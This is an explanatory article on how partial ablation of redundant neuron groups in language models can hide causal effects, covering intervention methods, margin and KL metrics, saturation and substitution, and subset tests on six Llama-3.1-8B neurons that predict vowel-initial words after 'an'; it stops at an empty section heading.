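# Incomplete group perturbation in neural networks: why disturbing part of a redundant neuron group weakens causal effects

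## Neurons, redundant groups and the interventions that test them

Incomplete group perturbation means disturbing only some of a group of neurons that do similar work in a neural network. It happens mostly by accident. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, test a neuron by switching it off or changing its value and then watching the output. If other neurons are doing the same job at the same time, the output can stay the same even though the neuron matters, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

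Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, describe six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, that make the model more likely to predict words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing all six severely disrupts this prediction. Removing any one of them has almost no effect, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

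### From a neuron to a predicted word

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) for each token in the prompt, and a stack of layers updates these vectors in turn. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

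A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer inside an MLP. On each prompt it takes a single value, its activation, which depends on what the residual stream contains at that point. The MLP multiplies this activation by a vector that training has fixed for that neuron, its write vector, and adds the product to the stream. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the whole output of an MLP as a sum of such products:

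$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i h_i(x)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, $h_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $v_i is its write vector. The activation varies from prompt to prompt, while the write vector stays fixed.

In the models that Geva and colleagues studied, a neuron's activation is a nonlinear function of the dot product between $x$ and a second fixed vector. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma families use gated MLPs instead. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes a gated neuron as computing two linear functions of the input, $g_i$ and $u_i$. Its activation is $\sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. This value can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron pushes the stream opposite to its write vector. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, so about 459,000 neurons contribute to the stream at each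 token position, most of them very little.

After the last layer the model compares the final vector with a fixed vector $e_w$ for each token $w$ in its vocabulary. The dot product is that token's logit, $z_w$. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Because the stream is a sum, a neuron's direct contribution to the logit of $w$ is $h_i(x)\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$. A positive contribution raises the token's probability relative to tokens that get less, and a negative one lowers it. This formula leaves out a normalisation step that many models apply to the vector. It also leaves out any indirect effect through later layers, which take the neuron's output as part of their input.

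### Measuring a change in the output

The two common yardsticks are the margin and the KL divergence.

The margin is the logit of the correct answer $c$ minus the logit of a chosen alternative $w$, so $m = z_c - z_w$. Take a toy vocabulary of three words and the prompt "She peeled an". Suppose the logits are 3 for "orange", 1 for "apple" and 0 for "egg". The softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The margin of "orange" over "apple" is 2, which makes "orange" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. If an intervention lowers the logit of "orange" to 1.5, the probabilities become about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The margin falls to 0.5, so "orange" is still the most probable word, but only about 1.6 times as probable as "apple".

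The KL divergence takes in the whole next-token distribution. With $p$ for the undisturbed model's distribution and $q$ for the distribution after the intervention,

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \ln \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

In the toy example, the three terms are about 0.37, −0.12 and −0.04. Their unrounded values add up to 0.20, where zero would mean no change.

The two measures can disagree. If the logit of "egg" rises from 0 to 3 while the logits of "orange" and "apple" stay the same, the margin of "orange" over "apple" is still exactly 2, but the KL divergence is 0.46, more than twice as large as before. Unlike the margin, the KL divergence reflects changes to words outside the chosen pair, but it doesn't show which word gained.

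For the effect of an intervention on a set of neurons $S$, Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, uses the drop in the margin:

$$\Delta(S) = m(\text{clean}) - m(S)$$

Here $m(\text{clean})$ is the margin of the undisturbed model and $m(S)$ is the margin after intervening on every neuron in $S$. In the first toy intervention, $\Delta(S) = 1.5$, or 75% of the clean margin. At 100% the two words score equally, and above 100% the alternative scores higher. $\Delta(S)$ is specific to one prompt, one pair of words and one type of intervention, and the same set of neurons may have a very different $\Delta$ if any of these changes.

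### Ablation, patching and steering

In every intervention, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt, overwrites the activations of the chosen neurons, and lets the rest of the computation proceed from the altered values. Both Yavuz and Shilov et al. do this only at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next word. The interventions differ in the values used to replace the original activations.

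| Intervention | New activation of neuron $i$ | What the experimenter wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Does the output depend on the neuron contributing anything at all? |
| Mean ablation | its average over other prompts | Does it matter that the neuron departs from its usual level here? |
| Resample ablation | its value on a different prompt | Does the output need this prompt's value, or will another prompt's do? |
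| Patching | its value on a chosen source prompt | Does the neuron carry the particular difference between the two prompts? |
| Steering | its own value, multiplied or shifted | Does pushing the neuron move the output in a chosen direction? |

The first two rows, zero ablation and mean ablation, test different things. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 4.0 on nearly every prompt and 4.2 on the one under study. Zero ablation lowers the activation by 4.2, but mean ablation lowers it by only about 0.2. If only zero ablation does damage, the model relies on the neuron's steady contribution, and there is no evidence that the neuron holds information specific to this prompt. Zero may also be a value that the neuron never takes in normal use. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally don't regard zero ablation as principled unless zero is the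 unit's default value.

Patching is the most selective of these methods, because the experimenter decides what differs between the two prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the rest of the sentence, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the original sentence changes the language but not the landmark. Zero ablation can't separate the two, since it removes everything the neuron was contributing. However, it needs no second prompt, and the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, recommends it when no contrasting pair exists. Heimersheim and Nanda list "resample ablation" as another name for activation patching in general, whereas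 Yavuz uses "resample ablation" when the source prompt is simply a different one and "activation patching" when it is chosen for its content.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) steers a model by multiplying each chosen activation by a factor $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing, $\alpha = 2$ doubles the neuron's contribution, a negative $\alpha$ reverses its sign, and $\alpha = 0$ is zero ablation. Other researchers add a constant instead, which, unlike multiplying, works on a neuron that is inactive on the prompt.

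### Necessity and sufficiency of a set

A set of neurons is necessary for an output if removing the set substantially changes that output. Researchers must choose the threshold for a substantial change. Shilov and colleagues zero-ablate the set and require a KL divergence of at least 0.7.

Sufficiency has two meanings, depending on the intervention. In ablation work, a set is sufficient if the output survives when the experimenter keeps the set and removes the other neurons in the tested layers. Shilov and colleagues allow a KL divergence of at most 0.2 here. They also keep a handful of "always on" neurons, which rank among the most influential for more than a fifth of all prompts. They further require that removing the set along with the rest of its layers produce a KL divergence of at least 0.7. Without this requirement, any random handful of neurons would count as sufficient in a layer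 that contributes nothing on the prompt. The attention blocks and all the untested layers keep running, so a sufficient set of six neurons still doesn't produce the prediction alone.

In patching experiments, a set of neurons is sufficient if changing its activations alone produces the new output. For example, if copying some neurons' activations from the Louvre prompt into a run on the Colosseum prompt makes the model output "Paris", those neurons are sufficient for that change.

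Heimersheim and Nanda tie the distinction between necessary and sufficient activations to the direction of patching. Suppose a model shows some behaviour on a clean prompt but not on a corrupted one. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run, and if this breaks the behaviour, the activations it replaced were necessary. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run, and if this restores the behaviour, those activations were sufficient. They use two imaginary circuits to show how much the results can differ. If component C fires only when A *and* B are both intact, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If C fires when A *or* B is intact, noising A alone has no effect because B is still there, but denoising A alone restores the behaviour.

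The OR circuit is a smaller version of the six-neuron puzzle. The set {A, B} is necessary, but neither A nor B is necessary by itself. A group can therefore be necessary even when none of its members is, and a search that removes one component at a time will find neither A nor B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, lists the fact that several redundant circuits may exist as one reason never to rely on patching alone.

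### What makes a group redundant

A redundant group is a set of neurons that are active on the same prompt and whose contributions to an output can partly or wholly replace one another. Suppose that ablating neuron 1 lowers the margin by 0.1, ablating neuron 2 also lowers it by 0.1, and ablating both lowers it by 1.5. Yavuz calls the discrepancy the interaction of the pair:

$$I(i,j) = \Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\})$$

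The interaction in this case is 1.3. A clearly positive value means that losing one neuron did little harm only because the other was still there. When the interaction is near zero, the two effects add up. Even then, the model's top answer can stay the same after one neuron is lost, because the answer changes only once the margin falls below zero. This is a weaker kind of protection, since the loss still reduces the margin.

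Neurons that fire together need not be redundant. Neuroscientists often infer one from the other. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) describes a vast literature on "ensembles", groups of neurons that are consistently active together and so probably compute or code the same thing. In a language model, this inference is risky. On a prompt that begins "The parents", one neuron might respond to the plural noun and another to the opening of a sentence, so both would fire but neither could replace the other. Shilov and colleagues also start from co-occurrence, but use a stricter criterion. They score each neuron by attribution, an estimate of its influence that multiplies its activation by the gradient of the output, and they link neurons that rank in the top five of their layers on the same prompts more often than expected by chance. They use these links only to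 find candidate groups, which they then ablate on fresh prompts to determine which ones matter.

Similar write vectors don't show that neurons are redundant either. Two neurons may write almost the same vector but never be active on the same prompt, so the inactive one doesn't compensate when the active one is removed. Neurons with different roles can also be redundant on some prompts. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts the names of countries. On a narrow range of prompts, the two may have such similar effects that either can stand in for the other, though their effects would differ on broader data. A group's redundancy therefore depends on the prompt and the output, and inspecting the weights alone can't establish it.

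"Incomplete group perturbation" is a descriptive label for tests that reach only part of a redundant neuron group. The literature has no single term for the problem and discusses it under redundancy, backup components, self-repair and overdetermination, a term from philosophy. In an example of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks strike at once. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so removing one cause at a time identifies neither throw as a cause. Mueller separates this from preemption, where one cause produces the effect and a second acts only if the first is absent. Backup components belong under preemption, and so does self-repair, in which later parts of the network change their contribution after an ablation and offset some of it. In a simple redundant group, nothing has to change after an ablation because the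 other neurons were already contributing.

In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and suspected that most joint causes have effects that simply add together, which would leave each cause detectable. The six "an" neurons come close to a counterexample, but their contributions are unequal and only partly interchangeable.

### Why researchers returned to single neurons

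For some years, most work on the inner mechanisms of language models avoided using neurons as units of analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. An Alignment Forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gives the example of vision-model neurons that fire for both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the neurons of the older model GPT-2, in which short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons. Researchers turned instead to learned features, such as those produced by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active features, in the hope that each one stands for a single concept.

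In 2026, Arora and colleagues reopened the question by comparing different kinds of units on subject–verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", and to choose the right verb form in three harder sentence patterns. For each kind of unit, they ranked the candidates by attribution, kept the top ones as a circuit and set every other unit of that kind to its mean. They measured sufficiency by faithfulness, the share of the original margin between correct and incorrect verb forms that the circuit preserves (ideally 1), and necessity by completeness, the share that remains when the circuit is removed (ideally 0). About 200 MLP neurons came close to both ideals, on par with features from sparse autoencoders.

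Two changes account for most of the difference from earlier results. The first was building circuits from the MLP's hidden activations instead of the coordinates of its output, which already mix the contributions of all neurons. This made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. The second change, which closed the rest of the gap, was a better attribution method that replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear substitutes when computing gradients.

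This is good evidence that neurons are a workable unit for causal tests, but weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning. The benchmark's sentences are built from templates. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are about as easy to interpret as learned features at the top of their activation range, but noticeably harder across the full range. But they also found that in many later-layer transcoders (learned sparse substitutes for an MLP), more than half of the feature activations came from features that closely match a single neuron. This suggests that switching from neurons to learned features is a smaller change than it might seem.

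The more immediate difficulty is the number of neurons involved. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily. The circuit for a single question, about the capital of the state containing Dallas, had 257 neurons. Not all of these can substitute for one another, but an experimenter who disturbs five of them leaves the other 252 intact.

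## How the untouched neurons keep the output in place

If the 257 neurons of the Dallas circuit contributed equally and their effects were additive, disturbing five of them would remove about 2% of the circuit's effect. An experimenter could easily miss a change that small, even though no neuron has replaced another. This is dilution, the mildest reason a partial perturbation looks weak. In saturation, the output barely changes because there was far more evidence for the answer than was required to produce it. In substitution, the remaining neurons can still produce the full effect.

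### Dilution

Suppose that $n$ neurons each add $a$ to the margin and that the rest of the model contributes $b$. The margin is then $b + na$, and removing $r$ of the neurons lowers it by $ra$. As a share of the group's total effect, the loss is

$$\frac{\Delta(r)}{\Delta(n)} = \frac{ra}{na} = \frac{r}{n}$$

Losing one neuron of six reduces the effect by a sixth, and losing one of a hundred reduces it by 1%. The interaction of any pair, its joint effect minus the two single effects, is $2a - a - a = 0$, where $a$ is the effect of losing one neuron.

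Real neurons contribute unequally, so the margin falls by the sum of the contributions removed. If some neurons push against the answer, removing part of the group can lower the margin more than removing all of it. With contributions of 4, 4 and −2, removing all three neurons lowers the margin by 6, while removing only the two positive ones lowers it by 8.

A sensible first assumption for language models is that the effects of individual neurons add up, because every neuron writes to the same running sum. Heimersheim and Nanda report that most patching effects are linear and additive in the logits. When Yavuz zero-ablated subsets of 12 neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the subset effects almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$). But the effects may not always add up, because a neuron also affects the margin indirectly, through later nonlinear layers.

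A diluted effect can be too small to distinguish from noise. Yavuz also tested three somewhat larger models at reduced numerical precision. Repeating the same interventions with different computing settings shifted the results, and the largest shift ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 logits across models. If 50 neurons shared a contribution of 12 equally, each would add only 0.24.

### Saturation

Dilution looks much more dramatic when the experimenter measures probability instead of the margin. Take a prompt on which the rest of the model gives a margin of −3, so that it favours the wrong word, and six neurons add 2 each. The full margin is 9. With only one alternative word, the softmax reduces to

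$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

where $m$ is the margin and $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. Removing the neurons one by one gives these values:

| Neurons removed | Margin | Probability of the answer | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.999 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
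| 6 | −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each removal lowers the margin by the same amount, but the probability hardly changes until the later removals. Removing half the group takes away half of its effect on the margin but only 5% of its effect on the probability. Although all six neurons are identical, the first removal lowers the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point and the fifth lowers it by 46 points, because by then the margin is close to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that when a single component adds 2 to a logit, the probability can rise by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value.

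The KL divergence is flat in the same region. Under the thresholds that Shilov and colleagues use (0.7 for necessity, 0.2 for sufficiency), a set must include five of these six neurons to count as necessary. Each of the 20 possible sets of three would count as sufficient (if nothing else in the tested layers matters) but not as necessary. The neurons are not redundant in their effect on the margin, even though these results look like strong redundancy.

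The softmax could explain some of the pattern that Shilov and colleagues call "redundant voting" among the six "an" neurons, because they report the effects of removing different subsets as KL divergences. The neurons promote vowel-initial words as a class. On prompts ending in "an", that class could have a total probability near 1 even though the model's top word averages only 0.57, since many words may share the probability. Measuring margins between vowel-initial words and other words would show how much of the redundancy doesn't come from the softmax.

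### Substitution

Substitution, unlike saturation, is still there when the experimenter switches to the margin. The simplest model has two inputs and an output that can't exceed 1:

$$y = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

With both inputs at 1, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Setting only one input to 0 lowers the sum to 1, and the output stays at 1. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. Each single effect is 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$.

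Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network of this kind to show how standard tests miss important inputs. One hidden unit computes $h = \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ and the output is $1 - h$. The hidden unit is off when both inputs are on, and it stays off when one input is turned off, so the output doesn't change. The hidden unit's contribution is the same before and after, so this isn't self-repair. Shrikumar and colleagues use the term saturation for this problem too, but it is different from flattening in the softmax, which an experimenter can avoid by measuring the margin.

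Gradients also fail here, because a small change in either input leaves the output at 1 whenever $x_1 + x_2$ is above 1. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is any attribution score that multiplies by it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains such failures by the local shape of the function, using $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$ as an example. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises this function by 0.993, but its gradient at 1 is only 0.034. Averaging the gradient over the path from 0 to 1 recovers the 0.993.

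Substitution is a more serious problem than softmax saturation when ranking neurons on a prompt. If the output is a choice between two words, softmax saturation shrinks every neuron's score by the same factor, so their order stays the same. A cap inside the network reduces the scores of the neurons that act through it to zero but leaves other neurons' scores unchanged, so the ranking can miss the whole group.

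Testing pairs doesn't always reveal substitution either. With three inputs and $y = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$, removing any one or two inputs leaves the output at 1. The individual and pairwise effects are all 0, so every pairwise interaction is 0, just as it is for neurons whose effects add. Only removing all three inputs reveals their effect. If the experimenter first removes $x_3$ and then tests $x_1$ and $x_2$, their interaction becomes 1. A zero interaction is therefore good evidence of addition only when the individual effects are clearly above zero.

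### Adding neurons instead of removing them

The capped model shows the opposite pattern when both inputs start at 0. Switching on $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to 1, and then switching on $x_2$ adds nothing. Removing redundant neurons therefore has increasing returns, with the last removal lowering the output most, while injecting them has diminishing returns, with the first injection raising it most.

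This symmetry holds for any two neurons. Let $f(1,1)$ be the output with both on, $f(1,0)$ and $f(0,1)$ the outputs with one on, and $f(0,0)$ the output with both off. Writing out the interaction under removal gives

$$I_{\text{removal}} = f(1,0) + f(0,1) - f(1,1) - f(0,0)$$

For injection, the corresponding quantity is the joint gain minus the two single gains:

$$I_{\text{injection}} = f(1,1) + f(0,0) - f(1,0) - f(0,1)$$

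The two are equal in size and opposite in sign. The table shows this for four models of a pair, each scaled so that the pair's total effect is 1.

| Model | Output | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both | Interaction under removal | Gain from the first, then the second, when adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, then 0.5 |
| Partial substitution | $\min(1,\; 0.75x_1 + 0.75x_2)$ | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75, then 0.25 |
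| Full substitution | $\min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, then 0 |
| Joint need | $\min(x_1,\; x_2)$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0, then 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda call full substitution an OR circuit and joint need an AND circuit. Patching results in language models tend to show diminishing returns. Yavuz found that patching subsets of neurons had, on average, about 80% of the effect predicted by adding their individual effects. The comparison isn't exact, because patching removes a neuron's old value as it inserts a new one.

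Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, treat OR and AND circuits as logic gates and add a third type, the ADDER gate, for effects that add up. They looked for all three in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They studied connections between attention heads and whole MLPs, not individual neurons. They searched for important connections once by noising and once by denoising, then classed those that both searches found as ADDER, those that only denoising found as OR, and those that only noising found as AND.

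The researchers then removed one or two connections at random from each gate. In OR gates, removing one hardly changed the KL divergence. In AND gates, removing one raised it about as much as removing two, while in ADDER gates, removing two raised it much more than removing one. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because noising had already failed to detect the OR connections. The test also used KL divergence, which makes even additive connections look replaceable when the model is confident.

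In the same study, OR gates almost always joined components that earlier research had assigned the same function, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions. Chen and colleagues also found that ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than either OR or AND gates. On this task at least, most of the effect seems to come from components whose contributions add up. It remains unclear how common each type of gate is, because the proportions depended on the search method.

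### How the metric creates or hides redundancy

In the six-neuron example, every pair has an interaction of 0 when measured on the margin. When measured on the probability, removing one neuron from the full group lowers it by 0.0008 and removing two lowers it by 0.0066, more than eight times as much, so the interaction is positive. The interaction between two neurons is 0.24 if three others are already gone and −0.24 if four are. These interactions differ only because the model starts at a different point on the softmax curve in each case.

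The softmax can also hide real substitution. Suppose the clean margin is 1, removing either of two neurons lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 6. The interaction on the margin is then 6 − 4 = 2. Each single removal lowers the probability by 0.46 and the joint removal lowers it by 0.72, so the interaction on the probability is −0.20. Removing both neurons looks less damaging than the sum of the single removals because the probability can't fall below zero.

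Checking whether the top answer flips is an even cruder measure. In the six-neuron example, the answer stays the same when any four neurons are removed and flips when a fifth is removed. Adding any two neurons when none are present produces the answer. The group therefore contains three non-overlapping pairs that can each produce the answer, even though the neurons' effects only add together.

The conclusion also depends on how much the rest of the model contributes. If that contribution were −11 instead of −3, the full margin would be 1 and losing any single neuron would flip the answer, so all six would seem indispensable. If it were +3, removing the whole group would not change the answer. Yavuz therefore recommends reporting the clean margin alongside any claim that a group is necessary or unique. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a discrete metric may give all the credit to one of many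 contributors just because that one pushed the output past the threshold.

The choice of metric has changed experimental results. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched attention heads one at a time in GPT-2 small on the same type of sentence that Chen and colleagues used. Two of the heads are known to lower the correct answer's score. Using corrupted prompts that swapped one name for another, Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they measured the logit difference, but only one when they measured probability. This is probably because the corruption had already made the correct answer improbable, so its probability could not fall much further.

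Both papers recommend the logit difference, or margin, which is the best choice for detecting redundancy because additive neurons look additive on it. However, a neuron that raises the logits of both words equally doesn't change the margin, and the margin can rise because the alternative's logit fell, even if the answer's didn't rise. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the individual logits as well.

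### Why training might produce redundant groups

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer of trained image classifiers and set the rest to zero, without retraining. For telling odd from even handwritten digits, about 50 of the layer's 512 neurons were enough to keep training accuracy near 100%. The same accuracy required about 100 of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10 and about 200 of 1,024 on CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs.

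Each of these layers therefore contained several working copies of the same representation, which Doimo and colleagues call clones. The clones differed only by small, uncorrelated noise. Averaging $k$ independent noisy estimates reduces the error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The networks' excess error on new images fell at about that rate as the number of neurons grew, so redundancy made these classifiers' predictions more accurate.

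Doimo and colleagues found that clones formed only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and training continued until the network made no errors on its training images. The same architecture trained on the same photographs without weight decay didn't form them. A possible reason is that the usual penalty grows with the square of each weight. One weight of 6 adds 36 to the penalty, while six weights of 1 add only 6 in total and produce the same sum if the six neurons carry the same signal. The experiments didn't isolate this effect.

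It's unclear how far these results apply to language models. A network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, still made errors on about 8% of its training images and showed no clones, even with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer. Language models resemble this case more closely, since they can't predict all their training text without error. They may fit a narrow rule such as the one for "an" almost perfectly, but it is conjecture that the same mechanism then applies to the neurons behind that rule.

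Dropout may also increase redundancy, because it switches off random neurons at each training step, which should discourage a network from relying on any single one. But the clones in the image classifiers formed without dropout, so redundancy doesn't depend on it. Doimo and colleagues didn't test whether dropout increases redundancy in networks that use it.

For language models specifically, Shilov and colleagues suggest that some neuron groups repeatedly reinforce one or two shared directions across layers. They offer this as an expectation and haven't tested it. The training equations make it plausible. With two candidate words and no final normalisation, the gradient of the answer's log probability with respect to the final vector is

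$$(1 - p)(e_c - e_w)$$

where $e_c$ and $e_w$ are the fixed vectors for the correct and alternative words. Because the residual stream is a sum, every active neuron's output gets this same direct push, whatever its layer. Neurons that fire on the same prompts could therefore end up with overlapping write vectors. The factor $1 - p$ is only about 0.0001 at a margin of 9, so once the model is this confident, training has little reason either to strengthen the group or to prune it.

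Shilov and colleagues also speculate about why some behaviours depend on so few neurons. A small dedicated group uses up capacity, but it may be worthwhile for frequent computations that need a precise answer because it reduces interference from other functions. They didn't test this either, and it would explain why a group is small rather than why its members overlap. Not all small groups have this overlap. In a seven-neuron group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one particular neuron raises the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

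## What happens when every subset of a neuron group is tested

A group of six neurons has 64 subsets, counting the full group and the empty set, and a group of 12 has 4,096, few enough for researchers to test them all. Shilov and colleagues did this for the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and Yavuz did it for groups of 12 neurons in four smaller language models. The results seem to conflict. Llama tolerated the loss of any single "an" neuron, but across three of Yavuz's models, changing one neuron was enough to change the preferred answer in a quarter of the cases.

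### The six "an" neurons

Each of the six neurons is in a different layer (2, 5, 8, 12, 13 or 14), so its layer number identifies it. Shilov and colleagues first tested the whole group on 8,000 prompts ending in the article "an", which they sampled without checking whether the group affected the model's predictions on them. Zeroing the six neurons produced a median KL divergence of 4.99 and changed the probability of the model's top word by 0.42 on average. For example, after "Diagnostic services play an", the top word changed from "essential" (probability 0.75) to "crucial" (0.33). Zeroing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

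On a small share of the prompts, such as "to give you an", removing all six neurons also had almost no effect. The model can presumably complete that phrase with "example" because it is so common. Something outside the group must support the prediction on these prompts, so even all six neurons can be an incomplete group.

For the subset test, Shilov and colleagues drew 100 prompts on which the group had passed their tests of necessity and sufficiency. They zeroed every MLP neuron in the six layers except the group and four "always on" neurons, then also removed each possible combination of the group's six neurons. The table gives the average KL divergence from the intact model for several combinations.

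| Group neurons still active | Number removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0 | 0.06 |
| Any five | 1 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 3 | 2.20 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 4 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | 4 | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 5 | 0.68 |
| None | 6 | 4.56 |

The number of neurons removed poorly predicts the damage. Removing four neurons has almost no effect if the neurons in layers 5 and 14 remain, but removing only those two raises the KL divergence to 0.65.

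The layer-14 neuron is the strongest by itself. Adding it to an empty group lowers the KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, a reduction of 3.88, but removing it from the full group raises the divergence by only about 0.01. The neuron's measured importance therefore varies more than a hundredfold, depending on which other neurons are active.

Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting". Each neuron pushes the model towards vowel-initial words, and together they push harder than the prediction requires, so the model can lose a few neurons' contributions and still make the same prediction. The neurons contribute unequally, since the layer-14 neuron alone does about as well as the neurons in layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 combined. They are also only partly interchangeable. When paired with the layer-14 neuron, four of the other five neurons bring the KL divergence below 0.5, and the layer-5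 neuron brings it down to 0.07.

Removing the neurons in pairs instead of one at a time would reveal an effect, but the most damaging pair reaches only 0.65, just short of the 0.7 that Shilov and colleagues require for necessity. On average, an experimenter has to remove at least three of the six neurons to cross that threshold.

These values are averages, so a single neuron could still be vital on a few prompts. The KL divergence is never negative, so if its mean over 100 prompts is 0.07, it can reach 0.7 on at most ten of them. The values for the full and empty groups are less informative than the ones in between, because the prompts were chosen so that the KL divergence would be at most 0.2 with all six neurons and at least 0.7 with none.

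### Could simple addition explain the pattern?

Part of this redundancy could come from the softmax, which can make neurons with additive effects look replaceable when those effects are measured by KL divergence. A rough calculation suggests this could explain much of what the table shows.

Suppose that the intact model gives nearly all of its probability to vowel-initial words after "an". Suppose also that removing the neurons moves probability to other words without changing the proportions among the vowel-initial ones. If $q$ is the total probability of vowel-initial words after the removal, then

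$$D_{KL} \approx -\ln q, \qquad m = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $m$ is the margin of vowel-initial words, as a class, over all other words.

With no group neurons active, the KL divergence of 4.56 corresponds to a $q$ of about 1% and a margin of −4.55. With only the layer-14 neuron active, $q$ is 51% and the margin is 0.03, so this neuron adds 4.58. The neurons in layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 bring the margin to 0.09, so together they add 4.64. If these contributions add up, all five neurons together should produce a margin of

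$$-4.55 + 4.58 + 4.64 = 4.67$$

At that margin, $q$ is 99.1% and the KL divergence is 0.009. These five neurons remain when an experimenter removes the layer-5 neuron from the full group. Shilov and colleagues found that this removal raised the KL divergence by at most about 0.01, close to what addition predicts.

This is a consistency check, not a test of the mechanism. The averages come from 100 prompts with different starting margins, and real substitution could produce similar numbers. But the tiny effect of single removals isn't by itself evidence of substitution. If the contributions are additive, removing the layer-5 neuron would clearly lower the margin, even though the KL divergence hardly changes.

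### A copying group that depends on one neuron

Other groups are much less tolerant. Shilov and colleagues repeated the subset test on three of them, including the seven-neuron group that copies names from earlier in the prompt. Its neurons are in four layers, between layers 23 and 27. One prompt, about malware disguised as a file called Delta.exe, ends where the file name should come next. The intact model predicts "Delta" with a probability of almost 1, but without the group it predicts "location".

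Removing one neuron in layer 23 raises the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the intact model is nearly certain of the name, a KL divergence of 7.37 means that the name's probability has fallen to about 0.06%. This happens even though the six other neurons are still available.

One possible reason is that the layer-23 neuron supplies most of the group's effect in favour of the name. Another is that the other neurons depend on it. Layer 23 is the earliest of the group's layers, so removing this neuron changes the input to the neurons in later layers and might switch some of them off. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by removing the layer-23 neuron while holding the later ones at their original activations. If the damage stayed the same, it would be due to the loss of the neuron's own contribution.

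The copying group is the easy case for an experimenter, because a one-at-a-time search would find its most important member immediately. Nobody knows which case is more typical. Shilov and colleagues found thousands of candidate groups but tested every subset for only four, all from their list of representative examples.

### The Lion King demonstration

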